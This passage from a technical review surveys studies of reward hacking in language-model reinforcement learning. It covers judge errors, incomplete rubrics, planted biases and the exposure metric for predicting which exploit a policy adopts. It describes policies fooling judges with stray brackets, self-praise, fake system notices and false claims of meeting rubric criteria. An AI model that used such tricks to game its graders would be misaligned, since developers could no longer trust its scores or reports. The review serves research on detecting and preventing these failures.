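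The exploitation rate can rise because genuine progress has stopped, even if false credits aren't accumulating faster. Once the policy reliably meets a criterion, that criterion no longer produces new credits, while an intermittent error can be counted many times. Progress did stop in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The policy still finished well above its starting point, so this run would not count as reward hacking under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's.

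Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the exploitation rate for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel scored both higher than the smaller policy. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much chance contributed.

As an outside check, the researchers tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain according to the published scores, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The weaker judge lowered the final score more by limiting improvement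 than by causing the later decline.

### How the judges gave credit wrongly

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table illustrates the types with invented responses to one criterion from the medical rubrics. The criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

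| Type of error | Share | A response that the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, which leads the judge to infer the rest |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that blood volume changes during pregnancy |

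Almost a third of the errors (32.9%) occurred when a criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. The grading prompt had instructed the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that these errors are general limitations of rubric grading, not blind spots of one model. Their method may have exaggerated the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each error, not its content.

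These errors gave the policy many small, unearned credits for answers that were on topic. A developer can't block them with a list of forbidden strings, and someone who reads a few responses may not notice anything wrong. The errors that ruined the runs with reference answers led policies to shrink their responses to "Thought Process:" or a single bracket. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the responses instead became about four times as long.

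### Rubrics that leave something out

A judge makes an error when it credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. A rubric is incomplete when a response can meet more of the criteria and still be worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate judge corrects the judge's errors, but even a perfect judge will reward a policy for exploiting an incomplete rubric.

To look for this second problem, Scale AI's researchers compared the starting model with the final policy from the medical run that used GPT-OSS-120B. The same three panel models judged pairs of responses to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. GPT-OSS-120B took no part in either comparison, so its errors can't explain the reversal.

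The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, both on these prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
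| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On HealthBench, the policy's rubric score rose by almost half while its overall rating fell. HealthBench can reveal some of the training judge's errors, but it is a poor check for this problem because its own rubrics also reward completeness.

The researchers offer an explanation based on what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults. A rubric's author can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to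 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Another result from the study suggests why longer answers scored higher. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.25 when it was given only the question and 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric. Most of the points it missed in the first case were due to not having the rubric rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. A policy without the rubric can still gain points by mentioning everything the rubric might list.

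Longer answers also contain more errors. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims than other responses to the same prompt, but the share of claims that were false was nearly the same. The trained policy may therefore have been no less accurate per claim. Whether its answers were worse overall depends partly on how much a reader minds length, and the instructions for judging without a rubric favored concise answers. Under those instructions, judges rated conciseness, graded factual correctness by the number of errors, and had to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. These judges were in effect using a brief general rubric, and different instructions might have narrowed the gap.

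A more accurate training judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and by 0.95 when the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The remaining decline is consistent with an incomplete rubric, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by retraining with more weight on faults.

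Motwani and colleagues report a similar pattern in fiction, using a far less complete rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B policies on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion improved throughout, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

### Models as the standard of truth

For almost every measurement in the Scale AI study, the researchers treated the panel's verdict as the true reward, but the panel members are language models too. To check their reliability, the researchers compared their verdicts with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and failures and is 100 for perfect agreement.

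| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel members agree with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another on similar tasks, and better than GPT-4o-mini does. But GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts equally well, so these agreement figures give little reason to assume the panel is right when all three of its models reject credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave. The exploitation rates of 15–28% in the GPT-OSS-120B runs could therefore partly reflect the panel's mistakes. The rise from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way, because grading by GPT-4.1 with physicians' rubrics showed a similar decline.

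Three judges from different companies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, so they may well share errors. The experts had labelled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained against these judges, so the check doesn't show how the panel grades responses from a policy that was. No human raters compared the policies before and after training.

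### Biases planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this uncertainty by adding a flaw of their own to the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric as usual, and the other checks only whether the response has a chosen irrelevant feature. The reward combines them:

biased score = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. With α set to 0.5, as in the main experiments, a poor response with a clean score of 0.4 and the right feature gets 0.9, which beats a better response with a clean score of 0.7. Because the researchers recorded both scores, they could see how much of any increase came from the planted bias.

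The researchers planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias favoured specific words, the tone bias blessing phrases, the format bias a particular structure, and the self-praise bias responses that praised themselves. The policy was Qwen3-4B, both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the training prompts came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, though it began much sooner in some than in others. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

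The next table shows benchmark scores for the task each policy trained on. For the VerInstruct runs, the benchmark was IFBench, which tests instruction following.

| Reward | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With format bias | 27.3 | No hacking |
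| With tone bias | No hacking | 43.2 |

All six hacked policies did worse than the policy trained on the clean score, and self-praise hurt performance the most on both tasks. Two of the hacked HealthBench policies still beat the starting model. A policy can evidently exploit a bias and learn something useful in the same run, so an improvement over the starting model doesn't prove that a judge is sound.

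Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of responses, did not reveal some of the damage. The policy with the self-praise bias from VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge is biased toward some of the same patterns.

CHERRL gives good evidence about causation, because the researchers know what they changed and can compare each run with one that lacks the bias. It gives weaker evidence of how often natural biases do this much harm. The planted bonus is large, works on every prompt and doesn't depend on the rest of the response. A real judge's bias toward self-praise may be much smaller and may only matter when the answer is otherwise plausible. The researchers also tried α values of 0.3 and 1.0 and found similar training dynamics, but even 0.3 is a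 large reward for one phrase. The clean judge presumably has biases too, so its score only approximates the true reward.

The planted biases also differ from most of the errors in the Scale AI study. Each planted bias rewards one recognisable pattern, whereas GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit for thousands of different criteria. CHERRL is a better model of cases in which a policy discovers a phrase or habit that raises its score almost everywhere, which can also happen without planted biases.

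### Claims of compliance and stray tokens

In *OPD Before RL*, Qwen3-32B scored answers to science questions against RubricHub rubrics, and the score served as the reward. One policy was first trained on a teacher model's worked answers. During reinforcement learning, its answers increasingly included claims of meeting the requirements in place of the required content. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it described the derivation without writing it out, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and added: "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.0 and gave 0.648 to an answer from another policy that wrote out the formulas.

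A search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses at step 600. The researchers then had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged responses with an added instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged responses lost 0.57 points on average. Only the judge's prompt had changed, so at least part of the weakness lay in the original instructions.

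Regrading lowered the other policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the judge in other ways. Only the 1.7% of its responses that the search had flagged were regraded, so its average could not have fallen by more than about 0.02.

Other policies have tried to persuade their judges too. Scale AI's researchers mention earlier work on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark, in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric judges. Both cases arose naturally and closely resemble CHERRL's self-praise bias, so CHERRL's large losses are more relevant to real training than its artificial bonus alone would suggest.

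The evidence from stories is weaker. Motwani and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy to write stories, using scores from a fixed rubric as the reward. This policy was a baseline for their method, in which a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs. The baseline's training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained stray non-English tokens.

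The researchers attribute these faults to a steady loss of entropy, in which the policy concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer continuations. The stray tokens may have been only a by-product of training, although they resemble the gibberish that some reward models score highly. To show that the policy learned the tokens as an exploit, the researchers would have to remove them from the stories and find that the judge's scores fell.

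## Which flaw a policy finds first

How often each flaw fools a judge in tests is a poor predictor of which flaw a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepted claims of authority more often than gibberish, but the policy trained against it learned to write gibberish and single brackets.

GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the policy writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Suppose the policy writes a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. In a step of 256 rollouts, the policy will write it about five times and be rewarded for it about three times (256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.07). If the judge accepts another pattern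 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.5% of responses, the policy will be rewarded for it about 1.15 times per step. An audit that measured only the judge's acceptance rate would rank the second pattern as more serious.

### Tests with seeded patterns

The main evidence for exposure comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with integer answers, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. It tracked 14 types of non-answer, including single brackets, "Thought process:", fake system notices and claims of authority.

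The 14 patterns made up only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with non-answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often each starting policy wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it.

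The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. By this definition, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs.

| Basis of the prediction | First exploited pattern ranked top (12 runs) | AUROC (24 runs with the four core judges) |
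|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Not applicable | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5. By this measure, exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate, because both give low scores to patterns that a judge never accepts. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which pattern wins when a judge accepts several. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. However, the 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not independent tests.

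The study also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it came from. Its researchers trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. Huang and colleagues had found a much smaller difference for empty symbols, but they averaged over many strings, and a single string's false-positive rate can differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

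Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure per step, so exploitation of a pattern that earned three rewards per step would begin around step 90. In the main runs, exploitation did not begin within 300 steps for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

The researchers recorded their predictions, then simulated a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified what the policy would exploit next in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run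 and 20 in the other before the policy exploited something else. A developer who bans one known string may therefore gain very little time.

To plant 14 patterns, the researchers had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than such patterns would make up in ordinary data. They then did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which ranking the two patterns by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by one of its two factors. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with the eventual winner listed first.

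| Pair | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by judge | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| 3 | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In all six runs, the policy found the pattern with the higher exposure first, and each onset fell in the earlier half of its predicted range. The first and third pairs used the same judge, which accepted the empty explanation 90% of the time in both. The policy found the other pattern first in the pair where it seldom wrote the empty explanation. It found the empty explanation first in the pair where it wrote that explanation more often and the alternative was weaker. The higher exposure was more than twice the lower one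 in every run, so these runs do not test cases where the two are close.

The test of dose was less conclusive. With the four core judges, out of 112 combinations of run and pattern at each dose, the policy exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. The trend's p-value of 0.056 misses the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for the study's five main tests. The design had little power to detect a trend, because all nine cases of exploitation involved just four patterns. The control runs fit the trend, since exploitation occurred in none of the three but in all three matching runs with planted patterns.

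### Why hard prompts carry more risk

The researchers split the problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts. The hard set contained problems solved once or twice, and the easy set those solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set. On the easy set, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

The difference follows partly from how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, giving each of those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is q. The standard deviation, with the usual division by n − 1 = 7 for a sample, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response therefore has the advantage

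A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted response has an advantage of 2.47 if the judge accepts only one of the eight, and 0.35 if it accepts seven. The formula gives 1.87 at an average acceptance rate of q = 0.2, close to the rate on the hard problems early in training, and 0.69 at q = 0.65, close to the rate on the easy problems. So an accepted exploit has about 2.7 times as large an advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

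GRPO also makes an exploit less likely when the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f and the policy's responses in general with probability q, the average advantage of a response that uses the pattern is √(7/8) × (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). This is positive only if f > q.

| Judge accepts the pattern | Average advantage at q = 0.2 | Average advantage at q = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
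| 30% of the time | +0.23 | −0.69 |
| 60% of the time | +0.94 | −0.10 |
| 90% of the time | +1.64 | +0.49 |

On easy problems, training discourages a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, because the judge accepts genuine attempts more often. A pattern accepted 90% of the time still becomes more common, but slowly, so a longer run on the easy problems might have ended with the policy exploiting the judge. The two problem sets also drew on different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

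The same formula helps explain the one wrong prediction in the masking runs. Exposure pointed to the fake system notice, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses overall, so the notice's average advantage was close to zero. When the researchers weighted this advantage by the pattern's frequency, the score predicted the core runs better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993, but still failed to predict the winner of that masking run.

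It also explains why the first pattern to spread may not remain the most common. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern overtook it before the end of training, although the other pattern's initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once "{" fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, then has a positive average advantage of about 0.34 wherever it still appears. Initial exposure therefore predicts which pattern spreads first, but a higher false-positive rate helps another pattern overtake it later if the policy still writes that pattern.

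Easy tasks do not protect against every kind of exploit. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, a 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes training a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under formatting rules, with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the model's responses by step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the ordinary reward, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted and the model always met it, and 77 steps when there were seven rules and room for gradual improvement.

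The model could earn the bonus without giving up the ordinary reward. Once every response met the easy rule, only "silver" could still make one response score higher than another. In the mathematics study, by contrast, an exploit replaced the answer and could earn no more than a correct answer. Easy prompts should therefore offer little protection against extras such as self-praise, which a policy can add to a good answer. The company's comparison appears to rest on single runs, so the order of the step counts may be partly due to chance.

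### Patterns that accompany good or bad work

Exposure does not measure the quality of the responses in which a pattern occurs. This mattered little in the mathematics study, because every planted pattern was a non-answer. Other patterns can occur in good answers, which changes how soon a policy adopts them and how much harm they do.

In CHERRL, the environment with biases planted in a rubric judge, Wang and colleagues measured when hacking began in each of the six runs where it occurred. They counted hacking as having begun once the bonus had visibly inflated the average score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring responses. For the first 60 steps, they also calculated an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses than in poor ones.

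| Training prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each dataset, the policy adopted features sooner when they were more closely associated with good work. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work, so the feature becomes more common and the policy has more chances to earn the bonus.

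The evidence is only suggestive because there were just six runs. Small differences in the odds ratio mean little, since the ratio for the format bias was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Frequency could also explain some of the pattern, because self-praise may have been rarer at the start. The onset also depended on the size of the bonus. For specific words on HealthBench, doubling the bonus moved the onset from step 91 to step 70, and reducing it to three fifths of its original size delayed the onset to step 133.

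Once hacking had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly to follow each bias, the starting model succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format also spread much more slowly during training, and a larger bonus barely changed its speed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on addition and subtraction problems with an exact checker. In some runs, they altered the checker to accept any response that contained a chosen trigger word. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy with the unaltered checker. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

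The difference came from what the model wrote around each word. It put "Certainly!" before otherwise normal working, so it still learned some arithmetic before every response earned full reward and the learning signal disappeared. When it used "python", it wrote imitation code and an invented output instead of a calculation. Results were similar across three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

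To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average GRPO advantage of the responses that contain it, computed using the exact checker. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to score above average. They trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Four of the phrases illustrate the results.

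| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from these results that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but the loss can't literally follow their product, which falls steadily down the table from +0.033 to −0.017 while the loss is moderate, moderate, negligible and then almost total. Phrases associated with good work led to a plateau, while those associated with poor work caused a collapse if they were common and did little if they were rarer.

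The result for "let me verify" is hard to explain by exposure alone. At the start, the phrase would have earned about 15 rewards in a step of 256 rollouts, far above the 1.92 threshold in the mathematics study, yet the policy did not exploit it. Egashira and colleagues argue that such phrases fade because they do not accompany correct answers. But the altered checker gave full reward to every response containing the phrase, so no update can have penalised the phrase directly. Perhaps the model wrote it mainly when its working was going badly, and so wrote it less often as its arithmetic improved.

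How often a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The formula for the average advantage offers a plausible explanation. At the start, the model solved about 20% of the problems, so using the trigger would have raised its average reward. Once honest accuracy passed 50%, using the trigger would have lowered it, so the exploit would have had to spread before then.

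The overall error rate does not capture this. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. When they limited the accepted wrong answers to only overestimates or only underestimates, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

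### How far exposure can predict real training

The evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, one type of mathematics problem and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. The policy wrote these patterns often enough to exploit them only because the researchers had taught it to. Fine-tuning data contaminated with exploits could have a similar effect in practice, but the study does not show how often this happens. A larger policy may also discover patterns that nobody thought to test.

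The threshold of 1.92 is specific to those 300-step runs. Prime Intellect found no lower limit when it asked a model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a single unusual word. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start, appeared in half of them by step 18. "Copper" and "ocean", which started at 0.31% and 0.47%, took about 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. The three lowest starting frequencies match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories, so they are probably rough estimates. This experiment also used a learning rate 100 times higher than the mathematics study, and the word always earned the reward. Still, it shows that rarity may delay an exploit without preventing it, and large training runs last thousands of steps.

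Chance plays a larger part when exploits are rare. If a pattern earns an average of one reward in the first 100 steps, it will earn none in that time in about 37% of runs. This may be one reason only half of Li and colleagues' runs on MATH collapsed. Exposure can still rank the patterns, but it can't predict when a particular run will first sample one.

Very low frequencies are hard to measure. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which still allows an exposure of up to 0.19 per step. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate the frequency of rare coding exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that made them more likely, then correcting for how improbable that text was. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end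 in exploitative code, not the kind of reasoning the method used. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but mostly in an easy test that compared models trained on exploits with models that were not. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

Applying exposure to a graded reward such as BERTScore requires some inference, because these studies tested only patterns that were either present or absent. BERTScore doesn't accept or reject responses, so it has no false-positive rate to multiply. The natural substitute is a pattern's average lead over the other responses in its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If repeating a phrase raises BERTScore by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the phrase has an average advantage of about 1, roughly the same as a non-answer that a judge accepts 60% of the time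 on hard problems. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the advantage is about 0.25. Exploits, like BERTScore's ordinary errors, would then have the most effect on prompts where all the responses score about the same.

A graded reward may also make the initial frequency of an exploit less important, because the policy may be able to reach the exploit in small steps. A policy that never writes 1,000-word answers can be rewarded for slightly longer answers, and then for longer ones still, whereas a policy that never writes "{" has no intermediate steps to be rewarded for. To audit a graded reward, a developer could check whether features such as length or repetition raise the score within groups of the starting policy's responses. This would show which way training is likely to push the policy at first, but not how far the relationship holds for responses longer or more repetitive than any in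 the sample.

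## Why verifiable rewards resist exploitation, and where they fail

A program that compares a number with an answer key never accepts "{" or "Thought process:", so a policy can't earn reward with those strings, however often it writes them. Other fixed programs accept some wrong work, and a policy can learn to produce it.

### The case for a fixed program

A typical program for grading mathematics problems extracts the final answer from the response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Nothing else in the response affects the reward, so a policy gains nothing from padding, confident wording or praise for its own work, all of which can raise a neural reward.

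The program also accepts very few answers, and different ones for each question. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that always gave the same number would be right about once in a thousand problems if the answers were evenly spread. The phrases that fooled LLM judges were far more useful to a policy because one phrase worked on most questions.

Finally, a model can't raise a pass-or-fail reward by replacing one wrong answer with another. If all the rollouts for a problem are wrong, they all score 0 and contribute nothing to the update, whereas BERTScore would still rank them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks, in which code that passes only some unit tests earns no reward, because partial credit might encourage hacks such as memorising the public test cases.

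This last advantage comes from the binary reward, not from the use of a program. LLM judges can also output 0 or 1, and programs can give graded scores. For calculation problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a rule-based reward between 0 and 1 that penalised answers by their distance from the reference, because this gave richer feedback than a binary reward and helped to stabilise training.

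### DeepSeek's choice

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that preceded DeepSeek-R1, using only rule-based rewards, adding an accuracy score to a format score. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining them would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the training process.

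The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. It had millions of chances during training to find a flaw in the checks, so the large gain on a separate test is good evidence that it found none serious enough to ruin training. The result does not show how well a neural reward would have worked on the same problems.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of training DeepSeek-R1 because it feared reward hacking. An appendix gives an example in which the reward from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The supplement to the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also has a section and a figure on reward hacking.

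DeepSeek had built this reward model with some care. DeepSeek-V3 judged each training pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. During training, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

However, the figure compares the helpfulness reward with programming results, not with human ratings of helpfulness. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model, but it may also have lost some programming skill because it was trained on other kinds of prompt.

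### High precision, incomplete recall

Rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's grades as the standard. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult dataset, that share fell to 78%.

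Many of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in form, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes", and a program needs a rule for each conversion. On general science questions, one of the three programs recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

Recall also falls as policies get stronger, because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and have more equivalent forms. A rule program that works well early in a project may therefore fail to reward a growing share of correct answers as the policy improves.

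A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. One configuration also predictably accepted answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. A policy could hardly exploit this error, since it would first have to come within one of the right answer.

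False negatives withhold reward from good work without rewarding bad work, and a policy can sometimes learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues altered a checker to reject correct answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese. It could still earn its reward only by doing the arithmetic.

### Sending only rejected answers to a model

Huang and colleagues trained with a hybrid verifier, in which a language model checks only the responses that the rule program has rejected and can reverse the rejection. This is meant to recover correct answers that the rules miss without losing much precision.

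Even a mediocre model can help when it checks only the answers that the rules reject. Before fine-tuning, the researchers' 1.5-billion-parameter verifier found 49% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct, and the rules accept 552 of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. The model would recover about 24 of the remaining 48 correct responses and wrongly accept about 11 others. Recall would rise from 92% to 96%, while precision would fall from 100% to just above 98%. In the researchers' own tests, combining the rules with the model raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

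In training, the hybrid raised the policy's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time. The largest gains were on the 2024 AIME problems, from 15.3 to 20.4, and on Minerva Math, from 37.5 to 41.2. The run that used only the rules did not catch up when both runs continued. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain from TinyV, another small model that checks only rejected answers. The policy's score rose from 51.82 to 54.46, and each training step took about 6% longer.

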